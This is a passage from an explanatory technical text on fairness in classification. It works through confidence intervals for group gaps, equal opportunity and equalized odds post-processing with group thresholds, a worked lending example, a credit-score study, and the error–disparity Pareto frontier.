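This formula is unreliable when counts are small. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method when any of the four categories (accepted and refused, in each group) has fewer than 30 people, and here group B has only 15 refusals. Their method draws many pairs of true positive rates that are plausible given the counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. With their default starting assumption, which favours no rate over any other, the interval runs from just above zero to about 22 points. The simple formula's interval narrowly includes zero, so a yes-or-no verdict on whether there is a gap would depend on the method. Ethayarajh's *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*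 (2020) calculates intervals using Bernstein's inequality, which avoids the simple formula's normal approximation.

Ferrara and colleagues object to the common practice of calling a classifier unfair whenever a gap exceeds a fixed cut-off, because it treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and of Adult Income, a census dataset for predicting high earnings, and measured gaps in acceptance rates. For one small COMPAS group, a cut-off of 0.1 would have led to a finding of unfairness in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result in every split. For a large group in Adult Income, the test detected a gap that the cut-off missed.

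But a test of whether a gap differs from zero can hardly ever detect one in a very small group. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the disparity is statistically significant. For equal opportunity, those 35 would all have to be people with positive outcomes. Finding "no significant gap" among 60 borrowers is weak reassurance when the interval reaches 21 points.

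Chance also inflates the average measured gap, since an absolute difference can't go below zero. If the lender's true rates were 80% in both groups, the measured gap would average about four points with samples of 1,000 and 60 repayers. The inflation grows with the number of groups compared. With 60 repayers per group and the same 80% true rate, the largest gap between any two groups would average about six points for two groups and eleven for four.

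Lum and colleagues showed that this upward bias affects all the common summary measures they examined. They prefer to summarize many groups by the variance of their rates, because there the size of the bias is known:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. The correction matters most for small groups, and in Adult Income some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members. On that dataset, only the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant differences in a model's performance between groups. Bootstrapping, a common way to get an interval, recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the data. Each resample adds noise of its own, so Lum and colleagues had to correct for that as well.

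### Why a gap of zero rarely lasts

With thresholds of 50 for group A and 30 for group B, the lender accepted 27 of 30 repayers in A and 18 of 20 in B, a gap of zero. Even if these thresholds accept 90% of all repayers in each group, a new sample of 30 repayers from A and 20 from B would show a gap of zero only about 8% of the time, and the average gap would be around seven percentage points.

The true rates are unlikely to be exactly 90%, however, because the lender chose the thresholds to fit these applicants. A threshold that accepts 18 out of 20 known repayers in group B might accept 80% or 95% of the group's repayers in general. The gap on new data combines this error with the sampling error of the new batch.

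A very flexible model can also produce a misleading gap of nearly zero by memorizing its training data. It accepts almost every past borrower who repaid, whatever their group, so both true positive rates are close to 100%. The rates can still differ widely among new applicants, whose outcomes the model has not memorized.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a procedure trained on a finite sample can hardly ever achieve exact equality in the population. They instead set thresholds that keep the gap within a chosen tolerance with high probability. Agarwal and colleagues likewise loosen their training constraints to allow for sampling error.

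With either approach, disparity still has to be measured on new people. Cruz and Hardt use 60% of each dataset to train models, 20% to set the thresholds and the remaining 20% to measure error and disparity. Because the last 20% had no influence on the thresholds, the results are a more reliable guide to how the classifier would treat new applicants from the same population.

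## Equalizing opportunity after training with group thresholds

The remedy that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016 changes only how the lender acts on the trained model's output. This suits a lender that buys its scores from another company and cannot retrain the model. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, point to the same advantage in fields such as criminal justice, where many tools are proprietary.

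Hardt and colleagues call the corrected rule a derived predictor. For each applicant, it uses only the model's output and the applicant's group, though it may also involve random draws. Two members of group B with the same score therefore have the same chance of a loan, even if their incomes differ. To design the rule, the lender needs past data on scores, groups and true outcomes, but totals are enough, such as the number of repayers in group B who scored above 50.

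### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender can see the model's decisions at the threshold of 50 but not the scores. It can only overrule some of those decisions at random. Any such rule consists of four probabilities, which give the chance of a loan in each group for applicants the model accepted and for those it refused.

In group A, the model accepts 90% of repayers and 45% of defaulters. If the lender gives loans to a share p of the group A applicants whom the model accepted and a share q of those it refused, the new rates are

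true positive rate = 0.90 × p + 0.10 × q

false positive rate = 0.45 × p + 0.55 × q

Following the model exactly (p = 1, q = 0) gives the original point on the ROC plot, with a false positive rate of 45% and a true positive rate of 90%. Refusing everyone gives the lower left corner of the plot, accepting everyone gives the upper right corner, and reversing every decision gives a false positive rate of 55% and a true positive rate of 10%. Any other choice of p and q gives a weighted average of these four points, so the reachable points fill the quadrilateral with those corners. Group B has its own quadrilateral, whose original point has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 55%.

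To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks one point in each quadrilateral, both at the same height, choosing the pair with the fewest expected mistakes. The rates and the expected mistakes are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Equalized odds adds one more equation, because the two points must then coincide. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write out that version and note that it can have several equally good solutions.

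The lender's best solution in the example is to keep group B's decisions unchanged and refuse a random 39% of the group A applicants whom the model accepted. Both true positive rates are then 55%, and the expected number of mistakes rises from 24 to 31. To raise group B's true positive rate to 90% instead, the lender would have to accept 78% of the group B applicants whom the model refused. Three quarters of those applicants would default, and the expected number of mistakes would be 38.

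Minimizing mistakes therefore leads to levelling down here. Both solutions meet equal opportunity exactly, so a lender that wants to avoid levelling down has to add a separate condition against it or treat refusing a reliable borrower as a more serious mistake.

### Searching for the best thresholds

With the scores themselves, the lender no longer has to pick applicants at random. It can accept the most promising of those it would otherwise refuse, and refuse the least promising of those it would otherwise accept. Hardt and colleagues find the best thresholds in four steps:

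1. Draw each group's ROC curve from past data.
2. Choose a true positive rate for both groups to share.
3. Find the threshold that produces this rate in each group, and read the false positive rate off the group's curve.
4. Add up the cost of the mistakes in both groups, then try other shared rates and keep the cheapest.

The table shows the lender's search, with every mistake counted equally. The example has only three thresholds (70, 50 and 30), so the lender can reach most rates only by choosing at random between two neighbouring thresholds.

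| Shared true positive rate | Expected mistakes in A | Expected mistakes in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3 | 13.7 | 33.0 |
| 55% | 15.3 | 12.0 | 27.3 |
| 60% | 14.0 | 12.7 | 26.7 |
| 75% | 13.0 | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 12.0 | 17.0 | 29.0 |

The best shared rate is 60%. The lender uses a threshold of 70 for group A. In group B, it accepts everyone who scores above 50 and a random one in seven of those who score between 30 and 50. This adds fewer than three mistakes to the unconstrained 24, while the correction that used only yes-or-no decisions added seven.

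The total falls to a single minimum and then rises, as it always does when each further increase in the true positive rate adds more false positives than the last. Ternary search can therefore find the minimum quickly. It compares the totals at two rates that divide the range into thirds, discards the outer third next to the rate with the higher total, and repeats.

The best shared rate depends on what the mistakes cost. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, the best shared rate is 55%. The lender then earns about $4,870, compared with $5,200 if it can ignore the gap between groups.

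### Why equalized odds needs random decisions

If no large part of a group shares the same score, the ROC curve is continuous, and the true positive rate passes through every value from 0% to 100% as the lender lowers the threshold. The lender can therefore achieve equal opportunity at any chosen true positive rate by using a fixed threshold for each group, without random draws.

Fixed thresholds are also the best choice if the curves have no dents. Where a curve has a dent, choosing randomly between thresholds on either side of it gives a lower false positive rate for the same true positive rate. Dents can occur when the score is imperfect, but never when it is the true probability.

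With a finite sample, the curve is a series of points and some randomness remains. Fairlearn's documentation applies its version of the method to hospital records of people with diabetes to predict who will be readmitted, with equal true positive rates for women and men. The resulting rule uses chance only within a narrow range of scores for each group. It flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and 37% of those who score between 0.096 and 0.110. It flags every man who scores above 0.104 and fewer than 1% of those who score between 0.099 and 0.104.

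Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups' thresholds must produce both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Fixed thresholds can do this only where the groups' ROC curves meet, which may be only at their two ends. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a classifier without random decisions can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. With random decisions, a lender can always adjust a classifier that is at all informative to satisfy equalized odds and still do better than guessing.

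Random decisions can bring a group to any point below its curve, but not above it. The groups can therefore share only points below both curves, so at each false positive rate, the lower curve limits the true positive rate they can share. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) builds on this idea with a method that directly chooses each group's rates from those the group can reach.

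In the lending example, the best point for both groups is the one group B reaches at a threshold of 50, with a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 55%. At the same false positive rate, group A's true positive rate is 60%. To lower this to 55%, the lender can apply a threshold of 70 to nine tenths of group A's applicants and accept one in ten of the rest at random. Group A's false positive rate stays at 10%.

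The effect can be large on real data. Fairlearn's documentation applies equalized odds to racial groups in the hospital records. The resulting rule ignores the score for about 45% of Asian patients, the group with the highest curve, and flags about half of that 45% at random. It does the same to 7% of white patients. The documentation calls this levelling down and warns that such random predictions are unacceptable in some applications.

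The next table gives the expected mistakes per 100 applicants in the lending example.

| Requirement | Correcting yes-or-no decisions | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| Equal opportunity | 31 | 26.7 |
| Equalized odds | 33.3 | 27.5 |

Discarding the scores is worse for this lender than moving from equal opportunity to equalized odds. So when post-processing does badly in an experiment, it matters whether the method had scores or only decisions. Tang and Zhang proved that correcting a trained classifier's decisions can never beat training with the constraint from the start, but they note that the proof does not cover corrections based on the true outcome probabilities.

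### Why probabilities and groups are enough

A derived predictor uses only an applicant's score and group. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the true probability of a positive outcome given all the features and the group, some derived predictor is at least as good as every other classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, including those that use all the features. The same holds for equalized odds and any other criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes.

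The proof replaces a classifier that uses all the features with one that uses only each applicant's group and true chance of repaying. Take the group B applicants whose true chance of repaying is 70%, and suppose the best fair classifier accepts the 40% of them who own a car. The lender could instead accept a random 40% of these applicants. The true chance already accounts for car ownership, so among applicants with a 70% chance, car owners repay no more often than others. Under either rule, 70% of the accepted applicants repay.

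The lender can make the same replacement at every probability in both groups. The new rule uses only the probability and the group, and it leaves each group's true and false positive rates and the cost of the mistakes unchanged.

The best rule is also a threshold. Suppose the lender wants to reach 12 more repayers in group B. It could accept 20 applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, of whom 8 would default, or 15 applicants with an 80% chance, of whom 3 would default. Accepting people from the highest probability of repaying down reaches a given true positive rate with the fewest defaults, and this is the same as setting a threshold. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) states the result in this form for probabilities that vary continuously, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*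 starts from the same rule.

The guarantee only compares classifiers that use the same features, so a lender with better data could still do better. The best fair rule may also still be a poor one. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend improving the features and the data first, and correcting the thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

### When the score is only close to the truth

No lender knows the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues therefore also limit how much an imperfect score can cost:

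expected loss of the derived rule ≤ expected loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the score is from the true probability. At each threshold, the share of people whose score exceeds it is compared with the share whose true probability does, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. The largest difference across all these comparisons is d. The formula assumes that no single decision can add more than 1 to the loss, as when the loss is the number of mistakes.

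The derived rule makes at most 2.8 more mistakes per 100 decisions than the best fair rule if d is 0.01, and at most 14 more if d is 0.05. A limit of 14 is little help to a lender who already makes 24 mistakes per 100, so the guarantee is useful only for very good scores.

The limit can also be far higher than the actual loss. If a lender's scores were all half the true probabilities, d would be large, but the lender could halve its thresholds too and lose nothing. In practice, the score only needs to rank the members of each group correctly.

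According to *Classification*, conventional wisdom holds that some models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, come close to the true probabilities on tables with many more rows than columns. When they do, adjusting thresholds is nearly optimal, but it may not be for other models. Srebro and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correction after training can fall far short of the best fair classifier.

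### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on the 2003 American credit scores whose ROC curves showed less accurate predictions for minority groups. They describe the data as 301,536 scores from TransUnion, a credit bureau, for people in four racial groups. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which gives 301,536 as the number of people in the sample, about a fifth of whom had no score. *Classification* counts 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

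In the study, people counted as defaulting if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days during a follow-up of about a year and a half. The common cut-off of 620 corresponds to a non-default rate of 82%. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at that rate, so a default costs it about 4.6 times what a good loan earns (82 / 18). They then calculated the highest profit the lender could make under five rules.

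| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Single threshold | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Acceptance among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Acceptance among non-defaulters, and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance overall | 69.8% |

A single threshold earns the lender only 0.7% less profit than the best separate thresholds, because people with the same score defaulted at fairly similar rates whatever their race, as the curves in *Classification* show. But both rules leave reliable Black borrowers at the disadvantage described earlier.

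Equal opportunity reduces the lender's profit by 7.2%. Reliable borrowers in some groups tend to have lower scores, so the lender has to set the threshold for those groups below the break-even point and lose money on the additional loans. For other groups, it sets the threshold above the break-even point and turns away profitable customers. The lender can still benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white applicants.

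Under equalized odds, the lender loses that benefit too. White people make up about three quarters of the data, which helps explain why the cost rises to 19.8%. The lender also becomes more cautious, and reliable borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

Demographic parity costs the lender the most, at 30.2%. The groups default at different rates, so to accept the same share of each, the lender must accept applicants far below the break-even point in some groups and reject applicants well above it in others. The rule also reverses the original disparity, because Black people who would not default become more likely to get a loan than others. *Classification* repeated the comparison for a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. Under demographic parity, this lender accepted Black defaulters at more than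 three times the rate of Asian defaulters.

Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so it can never be more profitable, and this part of the ranking was certain in advance. The study adds the size of the gaps in profit and the finding that demographic parity ranks last, both of which depend on its design. At the 620 cut-off, only about 2% of new loans would end in default, while 18% of people default on some account. Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

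They also had only totals for each group, so they could not retrain the score with fairness in mind. *Classification* warns that the results may therefore exaggerate the cost of each criterion. It omits profit figures for that reason and because its assumption about costs was arbitrary. The comparison also excludes people without a score, who, according to the Federal Reserve, were more likely to be Black, young or living in a poorer neighbourhood.

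### What the lender has to know

To use separate thresholds, the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. Fairlearn's version of the method requires the protected attribute for every new prediction. This can be a legal obstacle as well as a practical one because, according to Fairlearn's documentation, separate rules for each group may count as discrimination under American or European law.

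The lender also needs to know the group of each person in its past data, and those labels may be wrong. Even in the credit study, some racial labels were estimates. About 40% of the people whose race the Federal Reserve could find in Social Security records had given it before 1981, when the form offered only "white", "black" and "other". The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of them would have chosen one of the newer categories, such as Hispanic or Asian.

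Awasthi and colleagues examined equalized odds when the past data record some people's groups wrongly but the lender knows each person's true group when it decides. They proved that the correction never widens either gap if two conditions hold for both repayers and defaulters. Among people with the same true group and outcome, labelling mistakes must be unrelated to the model's decisions. The shares of mislabelled people in the two groups must also add up to no more than 100%. If either condition fails, the correction can widen a gap.

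Under these conditions, wrong labels mostly make the correction too weak. They mix the groups together, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one and the lender changes fewer decisions. In most of the experiments, the resulting classifier made no more mistakes than one corrected with the right labels, but it removed only part of the gap.

Finally, the lender needs true outcomes, and earlier decisions may have changed them. Mishler and colleagues simulated a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. A student who would have failed without a tutor but passed with one appears in the records as never having been at risk. In the simulation, minority students who needed a tutor had been more likely to get one, so more of their need was missing from the records.

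A tool with equal error rates on those records missed more of the minority students who needed help. If tutoring prevented more than half of failures, a district that followed the tool would give tutors to fewer of these students than it had before. Mishler and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without a tutor and equalize the error rates on those estimates, using a linear program much like the one from 2016.

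## How thresholds trace the Pareto frontier of error and disparity

A lender can narrow the gap without closing it completely. It could settle for a gap of five percentage points if closing the rest would cause many more mistakes. To decide, it needs to know the lowest error achievable at each size of gap.

### Domination and tolerance

One classifier dominates another if it has lower error and no more disparity, or less disparity and no more error. With a threshold of 50 for both groups, the lender from the earlier sections makes 24 mistakes per 100 applicants and leaves a gap of 35 points. The best thresholds for exact equal opportunity produce 26.7 mistakes and no gap. Neither rule dominates the other. Keeping group A's threshold at 50 and lowering group B's to 30 also closes the gap, but with 29 mistakes, so the best equal-opportunity rule dominates it. A lender that cares only about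 error and disparity has no reason to use a dominated rule.

The Pareto frontier consists of the classifiers that no other classifier dominates. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, trace it by solving one problem repeatedly:

minimize error, subject to disparity ≤ d

If the tolerance d is large, the limit has no effect and the solution is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which applies the usual threshold of one half to the true probabilities. Lowering d from that classifier's gap to zero moves the solution along the whole frontier. Error never falls as d decreases, because any classifier that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

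### Putting a price on disparity

The limit applies to whole groups, but the lender decides on one applicant at a time. It can get around this by replacing the limit with a charge for disparity:

minimize error + m × (true positive rate in group 0 − true positive rate in group 1)

Group 0 is the better-treated group, and m is the penalty on the gap between the groups. When m is zero, the lender ignores the gap. The higher m is, the more error the lender will accept to narrow it.

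Suppose a lender has N applicants, and one from group 1 will repay with probability p. Refusing this applicant is a mistake with probability p, and accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so accepting rather than refusing changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2p.

Accepting also raises group 1's true positive rate. Let s be the probability that a randomly chosen applicant belongs to the group and would repay. The group then contains N × s repayers, and each one the lender accepts raises the true positive rate by 1 / (N × s). This applicant repays with probability p, so the expected rise is p / (N × s). Altogether, accepting changes the penalized total by

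(1 / N) × (1 − 2p − m × p / s)

The lender should accept when this is negative. In group 0, accepting a repayer widens the gap, so the last term is added instead. Solving for p gives one threshold per group:

disadvantaged group: accept if p > 1 / (2 + m/s)

other group: accept if p > 1 / (2 − m/s)

Each group has its own s. Zeng and colleagues derived the same thresholds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms. They also proved that rules of this form achieve every combination of error and disparity on the frontier when probabilities vary continuously.

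The rule for group 1 is equivalent to p × (1 + m/s) > 1 − p. Without a penalty, the lender compares the chance of repayment with the chance of default. The penalty makes a loan to a repayer count for more than one correct decision in group 1 and less than one in group 0. The weight on defaulters stays the same because equal opportunity doesn't depend on decisions about them. Demographic parity depends on every acceptance, so its penalty moves each group's threshold up or down from one half by m / (2 × the group's share of applicants).

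Because the formula divides by s, a given penalty moves the threshold further in a group with few repayers, where a single loan changes the true positive rate more. If costs are unequal and a lender breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment, the thresholds become 0.7 / (1 + m/s) and 0.7 / (1 − m/s), with m now measured on the scale of the lender's losses.

Raising m lowers one threshold and raises the other, so the gap shrinks or stays the same until it reaches zero. The penalty never has to exceed group 0's value of s, because at that point group 0's threshold is 1 and nobody in the group gets a loan. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* uses a similar bound to find the right penalty by bisection, repeatedly measuring the gap at the middle of the range and discarding the half that cannot contain the answer. Since only the thresholds change,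 a lender can move along the frontier without retraining its model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* also controls both thresholds with a single number.

### A frontier worked out in full

Suppose a larger lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and knows everyone's true probability of repaying.

| Probability of repaying | Applicants in group 0 | Applicants in group 1 |
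|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 300 |
| Expected repayers | 580 | 390 |

Dividing the expected repayers by all 2,000 applicants gives s = 0.29 for group 0 and s = 0.195 for group 1.

With a threshold of one half, the lender accepts applicants in the 0.9 and 0.6 bands in both groups. It accepts 480 of the 580 repayers in group 0 and 210 of the 390 in group 1. The true positive rates are 0.828 and 0.538, a gap of 0.289. The lender makes 220 mistakes in group 0 and 270 in group 1, an overall error rate of 24.5%.

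To narrow the gap, the lender can accept more people in group 1 or refuse more in group 0. By the threshold formula, the lender's decision on a band changes when the penalty reaches s × (1/p − 2) for group 1 or s × (2 − 1/p) for group 0.

| Change | Penalty at which it pays | Most it can take off the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept group 1's 0.45 band | 0.195 × (1/0.45 − 2) = 0.043 | 0.231 |
| Refuse group 0's 0.6 band | 0.29 × (2 − 1/0.6) = 0.097 | 0.207 |
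| Refuse group 0's 0.9 band | 0.29 × (2 − 1/0.9) = 0.258 | 0.621 |
| Accept group 1's 0.3 band | 0.195 × (1/0.3 − 2) = 0.260 | 0.154 |

Accepting group 1's 0.45 band adds the fewest errors per repayer accepted, because its members are almost as likely to repay as to default. If the lender accepts all 200, it stops refusing 90 repayers but lends to 110 people who default. The net increase of 20 errors raises the error rate to 25.5%. Group 1's true positive rate rises to 0.769 and the gap falls to 0.058.

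The remaining gap corresponds to about 34 of group 0's repayers. The lender can close it by refusing about 56 of the 200 people in group 0's 0.6 band, chosen at random. This refuses 34 people who would have repaid and avoids 23 bad loans, so it adds about 11 mistakes overall and raises the error rate to 26.1%. This step is levelling down, and the formula leads to it because closing the same gap with the next band in group 1 would add more than twice as many mistakes.

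| Decision rule | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of one half for both groups | 0.828 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 24.5% |
| Also accept group 1's 0.45 band | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.058 | 25.5% |
| Also refuse about 56 people in group 0's 0.6 band | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0 | 26.1% |

The first step raises the error rate by 0.010 and reduces the gap by 0.231, a ratio of 0.043. The second raises the error rate by 0.0056 and reduces the gap by 0.058, a ratio of 0.097. These ratios are the absolute values of the frontier's slopes, and they equal the penalties in the table of changes.

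For penalties between 0.043 and 0.097, the decisions don't change. The thresholds move from 0.45 to 0.40 in group 1 and from 0.54 to 0.60 in group 0, but no applicant's score falls in either range. The frontier therefore has a corner at a gap of 0.058.

### Why the frontier is convex

The example's frontier consists of two straight lines, and the one nearer zero disparity is steeper. Closing the first four fifths of the gap raises error by one percentage point, and closing the last fifth adds more than half a point.

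If the lender may decide at random, frontiers always steepen in this direction or stay straight. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the first two rules in the table. Its expected error is halfway between theirs, at 25.0%. Each group's true positive rate is also halfway, so the gap is too, at 0.174. By weighting the coin, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between the two rules. The frontier shows the lowest error available at each gap, so it can't lie above that line. The same holds for any two points on the frontier, so the curve is convex. Zeng and colleagues proved this for every disparity measure that is linear in the decisions, including the difference in true positive rates.

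Convexity also explains why the penalty equals the slope. On a chart with the gap on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, all classifiers with the same penalized total lie on a straight line that falls by m for each unit of gap. To minimize the total, we lower this line until it just touches the achievable combinations, at a point on the frontier where the two slopes match. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* proves that every point on a convex frontier has such a line, so some penalty leads to it. If the curve had a dent, the lowered line would never stop at the points inside it, so no penalty would lead to them.

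When many people share a probability, the penalty alone does not determine every decision. At a penalty of exactly 0.043, the line lies along the whole first segment, and accepting all, some or none of the 0.45 band gives the same penalized total. The number to accept then depends on the tolerance. With a tolerated gap of 0.1, the lender accepts 164 of the band's 200 people at random and has an error rate of 25.3%.

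In this example, choosing randomly within a band greatly reduces the error needed to close the gap. If the lender had to treat everyone in a band alike, it could close the gap exactly only by accepting everybody or nobody, and refusing everybody gives an error rate of 48.5%. Under the same restriction, even getting the gap below 0.058 would raise the error rate to at least 29.5%. The rule that achieves this is strange because it accepts group 0's 0.4 band and refuses its 0.6 band.

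*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a similar example for demographic parity. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a positive outcome. In the other, equally large group, half the people have a 50% chance and half have no chance. Without random decisions, the only ways to equalize acceptance rates are to accept everybody or nobody, and both give an error rate of 50%. Accepting a random half of the first group and the more promising half of the second reduces the error rate to 37.5%. Agarwal and colleagues use randomness for the same reason in their training method, which draws one classifier from a set for each prediction.

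Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge that under a random rule, the same person could apply twice and get two different answers. Replacing the random rule with a fixed one may reduce accuracy or slightly break the fairness limit, according to *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), which covers decisions with more than two possible outcomes. The size of the violation depends on how many people share the probability at the threshold. In the worked example, refusing no one in group 0's 0.6 band leaves a gap of 0.058, while refusing everyone in it reverses the gap and widens it to 0.149. With a score that takes thousands of different values, the effect would usually be tiny.

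In *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue instead that the frontier may not be convex and that accuracy can drop sharply as disparity approaches zero. But they study classifiers that have a fixed decision boundary and make no random choices. They also measure disparity differently, averaging the gaps in true positive and true negative rates. Mixing classifiers at random would make the frontier convex under that measure too, so the sharp drop comes from the restriction on the classifiers.

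*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that in some populations no classifier can satisfy equal opportunity exactly and have non-trivial accuracy, so even a convex frontier may reach zero disparity only at trivial accuracy. For example, a lender may face two equally large groups whose features reveal nothing beyond group membership. Everyone in one group has a 60% chance of repaying, and everyone in the other has a 30% chance. The most accurate rule accepts the whole first group and refuses the whole second group, for an error rate of 35%. If both groups must have the same true positive rate, the lender's most accurate option is to refuse everybody, which raises the error rate to 45%.

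### A linear program for a chosen tolerance

A lender that has already chosen its tolerance can find the best rule directly, without searching for a penalty. Cruz and Hardt give a linear program for this. They wrote it for equalized odds, and the version for equal opportunity keeps only the limit on true positive rates. For each group g, the program chooses a false positive rate f and a true positive rate t:

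minimize the sum over groups of [n_g × f_g + s_g × (1 − t_g)]

subject to t_a − t_b ≤ d for every two groups a and b, in both orders

and (f_g, t_g) within the region that group g can reach

Here n is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would default, and s is the share who belong to it and would repay, so the sum is the overall error rate. The reachable region consists of the group's ROC curve and the points that random decisions add. With a finite sample, this region is a polygon, and the program's unknowns are the weights on its corners. The error rate and all the limits are linear in these weights, so standard software finds the exact optimum.

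In the worked example, accepting the 0.9 and 0.6 bands puts group 1 at a corner with a false positive rate of 0.15 and a true positive rate of 0.54. Adding the 0.45 band moves it to the next corner, at 0.33 and 0.77. With a tolerance of 0.1, the program gives the first corner a weight of 18% and the second 82%, which means accepting a random 82% of the 0.45 band, or 164 people, as before. Group 0 stays at its unconstrained best.

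Cruz and Hardt point out that the earlier method, ternary search, handles only exact equality and that popular software packages had no efficient way to allow a tolerance. They published an efficient method that does, and they trace a model's frontier by solving the program at tolerances spaced 0.01 apart. The program also handles more than two groups. Four groups require twelve limits on the true positive rates, one for each ordered pair of groups. Linear program solvers also output how much the optimum would improve if a limit were slightly looser, and with two groups that number is the penalty m.

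A small tolerance can remove the need for random decisions under equalized odds. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 lets each group stay on the edge of its own region, because the groups no longer have to share a single point. Zeng and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, if probabilities vary continuously, an optimal rule for equalized odds is again a fixed threshold for each group. Finding the thresholds now takes two penalties, however.

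### When the best rule favours lower probabilities

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the threshold result to many other aims and fairness measures. In its model, each decision has four possible results, because a person is accepted or refused and the true outcome is positive or negative. The decision-maker assigns a value to each result, and so do the people affected. Disparity can be any single score based on the groups' average benefits. The averages may cover everyone in a group, only people with a particular true outcome, or only people who received a particular decision.

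They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a separate threshold to each group's probabilities. The proof extends the earlier argument for thresholds. If a group's rule is not a threshold, the decision-maker can change whom it accepts so that its own benefit increases while the group's average benefit stays the same. Disparity does not change, so the original rule was not on the frontier.

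The surprise is that some of these thresholds run backwards, accepting people *below* a certain probability. Whether this can happen depends on how much a person with probability p gains on average from being accepted:

p × (gain if the outcome is positive) + (1 − p) × (gain if the outcome is negative)

If the average covers everyone and this quantity has the same sign at every p, every threshold on the frontier is ordinary. If the sign changes somewhere between 0 and 1, the frontier may include backward thresholds.

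Wilms and Heitz's example fits a medical treatment that saves people who have a disease and seriously harms people who don't. Treatment is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, so it helps on average only when the probability of disease is above 50%. The decision-maker gains 1 by treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 by treating a healthy one, so if it ignores disparity, it treats everyone whose probability of disease is above one third.

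Disparity is the gap between the groups' average benefits. When the permitted gap is above 0.18, the best rule uses an ordinary threshold for each group. At about 0.18, it treats everybody in group 1 and the patients in group 0 whose probability of being sick is at least 0.42. To narrow the gap further, it stops treating the patients in group 1 who are *most* likely to be sick, because this lowers the group's average benefit with the least loss of utility to the decision-maker. The rule is best only in the sense that no other rule gives the decision-maker more utility for the same gap. That it withholds treatment from these patients is a reason to doubt that such a gap is a good measure of fairness.

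Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it counts only people whose true outcome is positive and values acceptance equally for all of them, so the gain never changes sign. A frontier of error and equal opportunity difference therefore contains only ordinary thresholds, which favour people with higher probabilities.

Wilms and Heitz describe the thresholds as deterministic. This does not hold in the worked example, where 200 people are exactly at the threshold and the lender has to choose among them at random. The theorem also covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

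Group thresholds can appear even when a model never sees the protected attribute. Wilms and Heitz tested a fairness-aware training algorithm by Liu and Vicente, which had no access to the attribute, on the Adult Income data. They measured disparity as the gap in acceptance rates. At its most accurate setting, the algorithm treated the two groups alike. At a setting with a gap of 0.05, it accepted people in one group at lower estimated probabilities than in the other, though the transition from rejection to acceptance was gradual, whereas a threshold would make it sharp. Presumably the other features contained enough information about group membership to make this possible.

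Wilms and Heitz achieved higher accuracy for the same gap with the thresholds they set directly. However, they selected the best of 10,000 threshold pairs on the same people they used to measure the results, which makes their own curve look somewhat better than it should. They call the similarity between the two sets of decision rules anecdotal.

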